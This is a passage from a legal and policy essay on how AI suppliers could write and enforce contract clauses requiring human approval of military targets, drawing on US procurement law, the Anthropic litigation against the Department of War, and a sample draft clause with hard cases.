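While a dispute is pending, the standard disputes clause requires the supplier to keep performing, so it would have to continue providing the model to the unit that misused it. For this reason, Tillipman calls this kind of enforcement reactive. A serious breach by the government can excuse a contractor from further work, but if the supplier stopped and a later ruling found the breach not serious enough, the department could treat the stoppage as the supplier's own default.

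The supplier could also ask the tribunal to interpret the clause without awarding money. For example, a board might rule that an officer who has not opened an image has not "approved" the vehicle. The supplier would not have to prove a loss, and the ruling would strengthen its position if the department did the same thing again. This may be the most useful remedy under a standard contract, but tribunals can decline to give such a ruling and are likely to if the real dispute is about money.

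If a supplier keeps complaining, the department can terminate the contract for its own convenience. It would have to pay for completed work and reasonable closing costs, but not for the profit the supplier expected to earn later. The supplier could challenge the termination as bad faith, but it would have to meet the high standard of proof that Am-Pro failed to meet.

### An Other Transaction agreement

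The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to Other Transaction agreements, according to the department's guide, which Tillipman cites. If the parties wrote no dispute terms into the agreement, the supplier would probably have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, where the department could first contest jurisdiction.

Because the parties can write their own dispute terms, a supplier with bargaining power can negotiate rights that a standard contract would not give it, such as a quick decision by a named senior official, access to records during the dispute, or permission to pause part of the service. But the department can use the same freedom to make its own official's decision final or to cap damages at the amount it has already paid. A supplier that focuses on the wording of the weapons clause and accepts the department's usual dispute terms may have no useful way to enforce the clause,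 even if it is well written.

### Through an integrator

If the department gets a model through an integrator, the model's maker usually cannot sue the government for breach of contract, because it has no contract with the government. The integrator can bring a claim on the maker's behalf, but only if the department broke a promise to the integrator and the integrator is liable to the maker for the loss. Even then, an integrator that earns much of its revenue from the department may not want to bring the claim.

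Much of the military's use of Claude worked this way. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in Anthropic's case against the department, explains that the companies supplying Claude to the military accepted a usage policy containing Anthropic's two bans. The policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or the risk score that the military version of Claude recorded for each one.

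A developer in this position may have to ask the integrator what happened, and the department may resent the question. According to Under Secretary Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation when speaking to one of the department's software suppliers. Lin found nothing in the government's file to show whether the concern was legal, moral or technical. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to it. Michael still listed the question among his reasons for calling Anthropic a national security risk.

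### What a breach is worth

Contract damages normally put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Hughes could show the court its rocket bills, but the supplier here would have earned exactly the same fee if the officer had opened every image. It might claim that the strike drove away customers or employees, but tribunals often reject such losses as too remote or too speculative.

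*Bitmanagement Software v. United States* suggests a different kind of claim, though one that may bring little. The Navy had bought a modest number of licences for Bitmanagement's 3D graphics viewer through a reseller. It wanted to install the program across its network but pay only for the number of people using it at once. Bitmanagement went along with this on the understanding that a tracking program called Flexera would count the users and enforce the limit.

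From 2013 the Navy copied the software onto 429,604 computers but did not use Flexera as agreed. Bitmanagement sued for copyright infringement in 2016 and initially sought more than $596 million. The Court of Federal Claims ruled for the Navy in 2019 because Bitmanagement's conduct had authorised the copying.

The Federal Circuit disagreed in 2021. It accepted that the two sides had an unwritten licence, but held that the tracking was a condition of that licence. The Navy had not met the condition, so it had no permission to make the copies.

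At the damages stage, Bitmanagement asked the trial court for about $85.9 million, or $200 for each computer. The court instead based damages on the price the two sides would have agreed on for the Navy's actual use of the program. It awarded $154,400, made up of 100 licences for simultaneous use at $350 each and $200 for each of 597 users. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in January 2025, more than eight years after the company sued.

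A few words can determine whether a clause is a promise or a condition. "The department shall have an officer approve each target" is a promise, and breaking it leads to a contract claim. "The department may use the model to select targets only if an officer approves each one" makes approval a condition of the licence. If no officer approves the target, the department is using the model without a licence.

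A copyright claim could help a developer that sells to the government through an integrator. Bitmanagement had sold through a reseller, and its infringement claim did not depend on the reseller's contract with the Navy. A federal statute lets copyright owners sue the government directly for unlicensed copying, but they can recover only money.

The claim might still fail for an AI model. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), players of the online game *World of Warcraft* had broken its rules by using a program that played for them. The Ninth Circuit held that they had broken a promise but had not infringed copyright, because the rule did not concern a right that copyright protects. The department could similarly argue that an officer's approval has nothing to do with copying software. If the model runs on the supplier's own servers, the department may not have copied it.

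Even a successful claim would probably produce only a small award. If a tribunal followed *Bitmanagement*, it would base the award on the actual use, and the supplier's charge for analysing thirty vehicles might be a few dollars. A condition may therefore be more valuable outside court, because if the department does not meet it, the supplier has a stronger argument that it may withhold the service without breaching the contract itself.

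### When the evidence is secret

A supplier that has evidence of a loss might still be unable to use it, because the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Classified records don't automatically end a case, since judges can review some of them in private, but a tribunal can't decide a case if the central facts are privileged.

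The leading example is *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011). In 1988 the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a $4.8 billion contract to develop a stealth aircraft, the A-12. The work fell behind schedule, and in January 1991 the Navy terminated the contract for default and demanded back about $1.35 billion it had already paid. The companies blamed the delay on the government, which they said had not shared what it knew about stealth technology from earlier programmes. They sought about $1.2 billion more.

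The courts would have had to examine secrets about stealth technology to test that defence, and the government invoked the privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously left the parties where they stood when the case began, so the government could not recover its $1.35 billion and the companies could not collect their $1.2 billion. The parties settled in 2014, 23 years after the termination.

In a dispute over the thirty vehicles, the department could invoke the privilege over the drone images and the decision records. If the supplier could not prove its case without them, it would get nothing more, but it would keep whatever the department had already paid. A supplier is therefore safer being paid in advance than having to sue for the money later.

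The rule can also protect a supplier against the department. Suppose the supplier suspends its service after the strike, and the department sues for the cost of the interruption. If the supplier has a plausible defence that it cannot present without secret records, *General Dynamics* suggests that the department might not recover either.

### When the supplier made the promise

The government has much stronger remedies if the clause binds the supplier. Suppose a design requirement in the contract prohibits the software from sending a target to a weapon until an authorised user approves the target. The supplier knows that operators can skip the approval screen, but it delivers the software and sends its invoices anyway.

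The supplier may then be liable under the False Claims Act, which covers people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knows about the defect can also sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of any recovery. This gives the supplier's engineers a financial reason to report a fault that the department might never find. The Act does not help the supplier against the department.

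The government or the employee would have to prove that the defect was material, meaning it mattered to the decision to pay. The Supreme Court explained this requirement in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic where staff lacked the required licences and supervision. Her parents sued under the Act because the clinic had billed her treatment to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

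The Court held that an invoice can be misleading if it describes a service but does not disclose that the supplier failed to meet an important requirement. But it called the test of materiality "demanding". Describing a requirement as a condition of payment is not enough to make it material. If the government knows that a supplier has not met a requirement and pays in full anyway, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

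This would be a serious problem for a claim about human approval. If the department's programme managers had watched operators skip the screen during trials and had kept paying, the supplier would argue that they did not care. It could also cite Hegseth's January memo, which according to Tillipman directs the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." That argument is not conclusive, because the memo concerns restrictions on the department, and the approval screen is a feature the department ordered. Programme managers could weaken the supplier's case considerably by rejecting the software or withholding payment when they first learn of the defect.

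The government would also have to show that the supplier knew its claim was false. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court largely ruled out a defence based on vague wording, such as the argument that nobody knows what "appropriate" control requires. Pharmacies had to report their "usual and customary" prices to public health programmes. Two chains allegedly reported their higher list prices while charging many customers much less. They argued that the phrase was ambiguous and their reading objectively reasonable.

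The Court unanimously held that a defendant is judged by what it actually believed when it submitted the claim, not by a reasonable reading its lawyers found afterwards. An honest mistake about a vague term is still a defence. But if an engineer had written to a manager that the software plainly lacked the control the department was paying for, the company could not rely on a more generous definition it thought of later. Under the Act, knowledge also includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so the company could not protect itself by avoiding the question.

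### Remedies that need no court

Suppliers may prefer to withhold their service because court remedies come late and provide little money. Threatening to stop supplying a model that commanders rely on could influence the department far more than a claim for a few dollars.

Critics object that a supplier could cut off the system while soldiers are depending on it. Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, for the America First Policy Institute, that operations become uncertain when a "mission-critical AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses". He had also filed a brief supporting the department in one of Anthropic's two cases. In March, Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

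In Claude's case, this objection was based on a factual error. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model after deployment on the department's systems. Deployed models do not change, so to update one, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. A week after his first statement, Michael filed another that dropped the claim about a shutdown and discussed only the risk from new models. The department later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

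The objection is much stronger for a model that runs in the supplier's cloud. A sudden shutdown during an air campaign could endanger crews who depend on the model's warnings, and civilians if staff were using it to check targets against a no-strike list. No responsible supplier should want the power to shut down a model during a live operation, and the department has good reason to refuse to grant it.

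Two other forms of suspension carry less risk because neither would take a tool away from soldiers in the middle of an attack. The supplier could stop providing the targeting functions after 30 days' notice but keep the defensive ones running. It could also withhold the next version of the model until the department produces the missing records. Even a supplier that refuses to continue need not leave abruptly. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

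A licence that expires every 90 days unless the department certifies its compliance would be more predictable than suspension, because both sides would know the date in advance. But on a classified network, the supplier would have to build a timer into the software to enforce the expiry, and the department would fear the timer for the same reason it feared a remote shutdown. Without the timer, the model would keep running after the licence lapsed, and the supplier would be in the same position as Bitmanagement.

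The government may also refuse to let a supplier leave. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic told commanders to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until finding a replacement, because commanders had become so dependent on it. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to provide Claude without its restrictions. NSPM-11 adds to that pressure with its instruction to stop companies from preventing the use of essential AI systems.

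The contract could let the supplier tell the congressional armed services committees when it believes the department has broken the clause, using staff with security clearances if the details are classified. The committees can question officials and restrict funding, which no contract tribunal can do. However, notifying them does not interrupt any operation, and they can ignore the notice.

The dispute over Anthropic shows that a notice can easily become a formality. The statute Hegseth used required him to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical notices that discussed no alternatives, and Congress apparently did not ask for more. Lin treated the omission as a breach of the statute. If the duty to notify had existed only in a contract, the supplier would have had to enforce it through the slow procedures described above.

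### The two Anthropic cases

The supplier bore the largest known cost of insisting on these limits. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

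Each statute led to a separate case, and the two courts reached opposite results. The table is based on Lin's order and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, enacted after Congress grew concerned about sabotage of military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
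| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures temporarily | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the department, by two votes to one |
| What followed | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

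In California, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company notice and a chance to respond. The department's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin considered the email inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

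She also held that the statute covers covert acts and hacking, not open disagreement about contract terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a permanent injunction, a remedy that a board cannot give a supplier for breach of contract. Anthropic could obtain one because it relied on the Constitution and federal statutes instead of its contract. But the injunction does not require the department to honour Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude.

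The government had already appealed against Lin's temporary March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal against the August ruling as well.

In Washington, two of the three judges gave more weight to the department's judgement on national security. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, had worried that the model might not work as the government wanted.

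The result depended on the definition of a supply chain risk, which includes acts that "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its operation. Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that the words require no bad motive and took "deny" to mean only "to decline to grant or allow". CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case, so its criticism of the ruling is partisan, but the passages it quotes are clear.

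Judge Karen Henderson dissented, concluding that Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department considers unreasonable. A right to suspend service, an expiry timer or a safety stack that blocks unapproved targets would make a human-involvement clause easier to enforce, but if her warning is correct, the department could cite any of them as a reason to exclude the supplier.

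The department could reply that it has to know whether a system will work, whatever its maker's motives. That concern is legitimate, but the department can reject a product for that reason under ordinary purchasing rules, without designating the company a security risk.

In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, a supplier that openly enforces a limit would risk losing the department's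 business but would not risk designation under this statute. If the September ruling stands, the supplier could also be shut out of other companies' defence contracts.

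## What would a stronger clause say?

A supplier can win little after a breach, so a stronger clause has to change what officers do before a strike and make any breach easy to prove. The draft below is an original illustration, not legal advice. Nobody has signed or tested it, and targeting staff would have to try out its placeholder numbers. One version binds the department, and a narrower one binds the supplier. Both borrow from European and British texts.

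### What the European and British models offer

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are the nearest thing to a ready-made text. Public bodies can attach them to contracts for AI intended for uses that EU law treats as high-risk. The Commission calls them a working document, not its official position. They are based on the EU's AI Act, which does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

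Article 7 requires the supplier to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output;
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

This list is much better than "appropriate human oversight" because engineers can test most of it. But the oversight duties bind only the supplier. The article doesn't require the buyer to appoint an overseer or give that person enough time. If the department had bought its software on these terms, a working stop button would have counted as compliance during the strike on the thirty vehicles, even if nobody could press it. The list also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the annex for specific oversight measures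 is optional and blank. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, complains that the Commission's commentary contains little about putting the clauses into practice.

The audit article is more useful. Under it, the buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, and may appoint an independent auditor. The audit report sets a reasonable deadline for fixing defects, and a supplier that misses it is automatically in default. A drafter could reverse the roles so that auditors examine the department.

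British policy does address the military user. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits in advance. The ministry has a good reason to allow the second option, since a ship may have to fire at hypersonic weapons faster than a person could react. In a contract, though, the phrase would leave open how much human involvement is enough. An officer who told eight drones to search a valley for an hour would have set their operating limits, and that alone could count as involvement.

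The UK Government has told the United Nations that it has no fully autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. A weapon that chose its own targets inside an area drawn by an officer might therefore not count as fully autonomous. The campaign group Article 36, in *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, welcomed the recognition that some line exists but said the policy lacked detail. Three months after the ministry published the policy, a minister told Parliament that officials were still working on "further elaboration" of "context-appropriate human involvement", according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022).

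The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is more detailed and has several rules worth borrowing. It defines "must" as compulsory and "should" as recommended good practice, which would have prevented any argument about Google's "should not". It covers software that helps people decide, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems. For every agreed use, staff must set out where humans are involved and who is accountable, and must review this if the use changes. They must also limit the system's behaviour, whether by place, time or function.

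JSP 936 would still make a poor contract term. Many of its duties depend on words such as "appropriate" and "commensurate", and its cover note describes it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk. This flexibility is sensible for a ministry supervising everything from personnel software to weapons, but it gives a supplier very little to enforce.

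### When to be precise

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed this choice in a 1992 article, *Rules Versus Standards*. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles what the law requires before people act, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves a court to settle it afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards are harder to use because drivers have to guess what a court will say and the court has to work it out each time. Kaplow concluded that rules make more sense for conduct that happens often.

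By that test, target approval needs rules, because the United States was striking hundreds of targets a day in Iran. The case for rules is even stronger in military contracts. Courts usually make a standard clearer by applying it, but none appears to have applied one to human involvement in an attack, and secrecy will keep many disputes from being decided. Governments have still mostly chosen standards. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army publication. The Senate committee's defence bill reuses the directive's phrase about human judgement but, according to NOTUS, does not describe what that judgement would look like.

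A precise rule is easy to game when people can comply with it without serving its purpose. For example, an officer can keep a target on screen for a minimum viewing time without studying it. A rule that an approval lapses after an hour is harder to game, because stale approvals are themselves the danger. The draft therefore uses precise rules for who decides, about which target, where and for how long. For the quality of the officer's thinking, it uses a general standard, which will rarely be enough to win a case by itself but may cover an officer who follows every step without paying attention.

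### The draft, part by part

> **1. Definitions.** A *lethal decision* is the choice to attack a particular target or set of targets. It does not include finding, tracking or ranking them. A *target* is one person, vehicle, vessel, aircraft, building or other object. The *covered system* is the supplier's model, including later versions, and any software that uses its output. An *authorised officer* is a person whom the department has named in writing to make lethal decisions and who has passed the test in part 5. To *review* a target is to examine the information in part 4, record a provisional answer before seeing the covered system's recommendation, and then decide. A person who goes through these steps without considering the evidence has not reviewed the target.

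These definitions are meant to stop the department from escaping the clause by calling a weapon semi-autonomous or a model "decision support", or by dividing the work among several programs. They also depart from the directive, in which the Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying one target or "a specific group of targets". They would require a good deal of bookkeeping, because the department would have to trace the model's output through other companies' software and through slides that analysts typed by hand.

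> **2. Duty.** The department shall not attack a target selected wholly or partly on the basis of the covered system's output until an authorised officer has reviewed that target and made the lethal decision to attack it. The department may use the covered system to select targets only on this condition.

Unlike the published clauses, this one specifies who must act and what they must do, and it applies whether or not department policy already requires human control. The second sentence makes review a condition of the licence, which may help a supplier justify withholding its service. The clause would slow the department's use of these systems, and speed is one of the main reasons it buys them.

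> **3. Scope of an approval.** Each approval covers one target, inside an area that the officer marks on a map. It lapses as soon as the target leaves the area, and in any case after one hour if the target can move or 24 hours if it cannot. A new review starts a new period. A weapon that loses contact with its operator may complete an attack only while the approval is valid, and shall otherwise break off the attack. An officer shall review no more than six targets in any hour.

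Under this part, nobody could use Monday's approval to attack a lorry on Thursday. The approval of the thirty vehicles would have lapsed an hour before the drones left, and reviewing them properly would have taken five officers an hour. The hourly limit guards against review gradually becoming careless. It allows an average of ten minutes per target, but an officer could still decide an urgent case in one minute.

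Planners would find this part burdensome. Planning usually starts days ahead, so someone would have to review a fixed target again on the day of the attack. Some crews would run out of time on the way and have to bring their weapons home.

> **4. Information and refusal.** Before deciding, the officer shall see the newest image or other sensor data and its age, one source that does not rely on the same data, any protected sites nearby, and every warning about old or missing intelligence. The officer may refuse or postpone any attack, and nobody shall punish an honest refusal. Before overruling a refusal, a superior shall review the target as an authorised officer.

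Under this part, an officer would at least have had to see the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed before the strike on the school in Minab. JSP 936 similarly recommends that staff identify alternative sources when AI advises an operator, but it uses "should" rather than "must".

Sometimes there will be no second source, and a valid target will escape. The protection for refusals may be even harder to negotiate. An honest refusal can look like disobedience, and the department could reasonably object to a software contract that regulates military discipline.

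> **5. Records and tests.** For each target, the department shall record who decided, what the screen showed, the provisional and final answers, the times and the reason. It shall send the supplier a signed hash of each day's records. If the department cannot produce the record of a review, the parties shall treat the target as unreviewed. Every 90 days, each authorised officer shall take a test that contains 61 known errors. An officer who misses more than two shall retrain before reviewing further targets.

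The third sentence matters most in a dispute, because it puts the burden of proof on the department, which holds the records. It is also harsh, because if a server failed and lost the records of a hundred careful reviews, each review could count as a breach.

Testing would also take an officer about 20 hours every 90 days, assuming the examiners mix the 61 errors with 61 sound recommendations and the officer reviews six recommendations an hour.

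> **6. Audit.** The parties shall jointly choose two auditors with security clearances. Every three months, the department shall let the auditors read the part 5 records on its own network and compare them with the supplier's logs and the number of weapons released. The auditors shall tell the supplier the number and kind of breaches they found, but not the targets or locations.

A supplier cannot complain about a strike it never learns of. This part of the clause would let it learn of breaches without learning military secrets. The audits are quarterly because a two-year agreement leaves little time to act on annual ones. However, every auditor is another person who could leak, and the department might decide that even the number of breaches is classified.

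> **7. Exceptions.** A commander may suspend part 2 only to intercept missiles, shells or uncrewed craft that are attacking (a) a base or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle, or (b) an uncrewed vehicle or vessel. An operator shall be able to stop the defence at any time. The suspension ends after 24 hours unless a more senior officer renews it with written reasons. The department shall report each use to the auditors within 72 hours.

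The list is based on the defensive weapons that Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review, but it is narrower. The directive lets those weapons engage "materiel", which could include a crewed aircraft. The expiry date and the report are meant to stop an emergency exception from becoming routine. Requiring a report after the event would not be unusual, since the Senate bill would have the department report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS.

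Emil Michael's objection has some force here, because no list will cover every emergency. A unit under artillery fire would have to wait for an officer to review each enemy gun before the system could fire back at it.

> **8. Fixed text.** This clause applies as written on the date of signature, even if later policy permits more. The department shall also follow any later law or policy that is stricter. The parties shall reconsider the numbers every six months and may change them only in writing.

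The White House ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09, the underlying policy, partly to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to a passage that Senator Gallego's office quoted. A clause with fixed text protects the supplier from that revision, but it could complicate the officers' work. If one platform runs several companies' models, officers would have to follow a different rule for each model or apply the strictest rule to all of them.

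> **9. Integrators.** An integrator shall not deliver the covered system to the department until its own contract with the department contains this clause. That contract shall state that the supplier may enforce the clause.

This part gives the developer a matching promise from the department, which it would otherwise lack. American courts sometimes let a third party enforce a government contract made for its benefit, so the last sentence might give the developer a claim of its own, though nobody has tested this for a human-involvement clause. JSP 936 also deals with chains of suppliers, but it protects the ministry by requiring suppliers that build on other companies' software to show that the software has not made the result less trustworthy. A developer that insists on this part may lose business, because an integrator in a hurry may choose a rival model that comes without conditions.

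> **10. Consequences.** If the auditors report a breach, the department shall correct its cause within 30 days. If the department does not, the supplier may withhold new versions of the model. If the auditors report the same kind of breach twice in a row, the supplier may end the targeting functions on 30 days' notice and inform the congressional armed services committees. The supplier shall not interrupt the system during an operation.

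These steps adapt the European audit article. They give the supplier options between a claim for a few dollars and a sudden shutdown, and none of them requires a court. But the withheld version might be more accurate, in which case withholding it would make mistaken strikes more likely. The supplier would also face the risk of exclusion that the Washington ruling against Anthropic created.

### The supplier's version

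The second version is a design requirement. It uses the same definitions.

> The supplier shall build the covered system so that it:
>
> (a) shows the officer the part 4 information and takes a provisional answer before it displays a recommendation;
>
> (b) sends no target to a weapon, or to software that controls one, until an authorised officer has approved that target;
>
> (c) makes refusing as quick as approving, and offers no button that approves several targets at once;
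>
> (d) cancels an approval when its time runs out or the target leaves the area;
>
> (e) writes and signs the record of each decision;
>
> (f) turns on the defensive mode in part 7 only on a commander's order, and turns it off after 24 hours unless a more senior officer renews it.
>
> The supplier shall demonstrate these functions to the department's testers before delivery and after every update. Neither party shall remove them without amending this agreement.

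The department would probably accept this version more readily, because it would be ordering features instead of accepting limits. The supplier would take on more risk, including liability for false claims if it knowingly delivers software without those features. A company that supplies only a language model may not be able to make these promises, since the integrator usually builds the approval screen. In that case, the integrator should make them.

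| Part of the draft | As a use restriction on the department | As a design requirement on the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review of each target | Yes | No: the software can require clicks but not thought |
| Protection for officers who refuse | Yes | No |
| Tests of officers | Yes | No, though the software can run them |
| Audit of the department's files | Yes | No |
| Protection against looser policy | Yes | Partly: the functions stay, but the department may use them carelessly |
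| Evidence before recommendation | Only if the software allows it | Yes |
| Automatic expiry of approvals | No: staff would have to watch the clock | Yes |
| Records | The department keeps and discloses them | The software creates and signs them |

### Four hard cases

#### A list of 200 targets approved together

Under the draft, one signature on the list is not enough. The time and staff needed to comply depend on the targets. Three officers could review 200 buildings in just over 11 hours, and every approval would still be valid at the end. If the targets were vehicles and the department wanted to attack them all at once, it would need 34 officers, because each could have only six valid approvals at any moment. Some commanders would call that unworkable, while others might conclude that nobody should attack 200 moving vehicles at once based on software recommendations.

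The draft works less well if analysts chose 120 of the targets and took 80 from the model. It covers only the 80, and once staff merge the lists, an auditor may not be able to tell which targets those were. The draft also does not address the combined effect of the attacks. Fifteen officers might each reasonably approve an attack on one electrical substation without any of them deciding to black out the city. A commander would still need to judge the list as a whole, which the draft does not require.

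#### A loitering munition sent to search an area

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. Some can do this without human control. Israel's Harpy has hunted enemy radars since the early 1990s, and Russia's V2U can reportedly choose its own targets where jamming blocks radio control, according to Just Security.

Directive 3000.09 would allow such a munition after senior review, and British policy might accept limits on its search area and time. Under the draft, if the supplier's model selects the target, the munition must send back an image and wait for an officer's decision. If it cannot, it must abandon the attack.

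That answer is clear but possibly too strict. A radar transmitting from an empty hillside poses little risk to civilians, and the enemy will probably jam the link. The parties could add an exception for radars, but civilian airports have radars too.

The clause also leaves a gap when the model only proposes the search area and another company's software in the munition picks the target. The department would say that the model selected an area, not a target. The supplier would say that the target was chosen "partly on the basis of" the model's output, because the munition would otherwise have been elsewhere. A board could accept either argument. The drafter could close the gap by extending the clause to targets found "in an area that the covered system proposed".

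#### A ship facing a missile salvo

The exception applies here. The captain turns on the defensive mode and the system fires at incoming missiles by itself, while an operator watches and can stop it. The department reports to the auditors within 72 hours. The captain doesn't have to phone the supplier, a requirement Michael complained about with Anthropic.

The operator may have little control, because with missiles seconds away a person can stop the system from firing again but can hardly judge each shot. The draft allows this because the targets are missiles and drones with nobody aboard. If the system misidentified an airliner as a missile and fired, the department would be in breach, since the exception does not cover crewed aircraft, but the captain might have had no realistic way to prevent the shot.

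The exception is also limited to the missiles. If the crew wants to use the model to destroy the launchers on shore, an officer must review each one. Reviewing one launcher might take a minute, but if there are twenty, a single officer would reach the hourly limit after six, while the other fourteen might be reloading. This is the draft's worst result, and a commander would have good reason to refuse to sign without a higher limit for launchers that are firing.

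#### A drone that loses its link

Many weapons can keep operating after losing contact with their operator. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a target the operator had selected after the connection failed, and the Ukrainian drones that struck Russian airfields in June 2025 could adjust their flight paths without a signal, as Just Security reports. Directive 3000.09 sets general limits on time and area but has no specific rule for a lost link. JSP 936 tells staff to consider carefully whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", but does not specify which.

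The draft specifies what the drone may do if it loses its link. If an officer approved a truck at 09:00 and the link fails at 09:20, the drone may attack the truck until 10:00, as long as it stays inside the marked area. If the drone has found a different, unapproved truck, it must break off. An enemy could therefore protect unapproved targets by jamming the link, and the department would certainly raise this in negotiations.

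The draft's answer works less well if a school bus parks beside the approved truck at 09:30. The officer may see the bus through another drone's camera but cannot call off the attack. A shorter time limit after the link fails, perhaps five minutes, would reduce this risk, but fewer attacks would succeed. The auditors could confirm what the officer approved at 09:00, but if the drone destroyed itself and sent nothing back, they might never learn whether it hit the same truck.

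## Should contracts set these limits at all?

Better drafting cannot answer the objection that a company should not set conditions on a government's use of force. That objection is strong when a supplier wants a say in individual strikes, but much weaker when the department accepts the conditions before it buys. A law would be a better place for most of these limits because it would bind the department whichever company supplied the model. A Senate draft of such a law leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined, and Congress does not appear to have passed it.

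### Who decides on lawful force

The Pentagon's first argument is democratic authority. Military officers answer to an elected president and Congress, while the head of an AI company is unelected. A department official told NOTUS that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". If a commander will be held accountable for a strike and the supplier will not, the commander has the better claim to decide. The department also argues that commanders cannot depend on a tool its maker may switch off. That concern is reasonable when the model runs in the supplier's cloud.

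However, a clause binds the department only if the department signs it. Officials were acting for an elected government when they accepted Anthropic's restrictions in July 2025, and the ruling in California left them free to buy elsewhere later. Democratic authority gives the department a good reason to refuse a clause, but it does not require a company to sell without one.

The Pentagon's argument is stronger when the military cannot replace a product, because a supplier's condition then works much like a veto. It is also stronger when the supplier judges cases one at a time. The AI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that companies should not be making a state's decisions in war. A company that had to approve each exception by telephone would be making such decisions. Michael says Anthropic proposed this arrangement, which Anthropic denies. Under the draft in the previous section, the supplier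 approves no targets.

### What the sellers say

Anthropic argues that a seller may decline uses it thinks unsafe. According to Tillipman, the company also says its Pentagon contracts never covered fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, which would mean the department was asking for uses it had not bought.

The company also argues that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A model's maker often knows its weaknesses best, so the department should take this warning seriously. But reliability can improve, and a company that has publicly defended a limit may be slow to admit that its reason no longer applies. An independent tester would be a better judge of reliability. If a model eventually made fewer mistakes than the officers checking it, the case for human approval would have to rest on responsibility instead.

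Hegseth's January memo, by contrast, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which suggests the department would accept some unreliability in exchange for speed.

OpenAI relies on technical safeguards and cooperation with the Pentagon. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions," but said the Pentagon would listen to the company's technical expertise. The weakness of these safeguards is that the customer has to tolerate them. Altman hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

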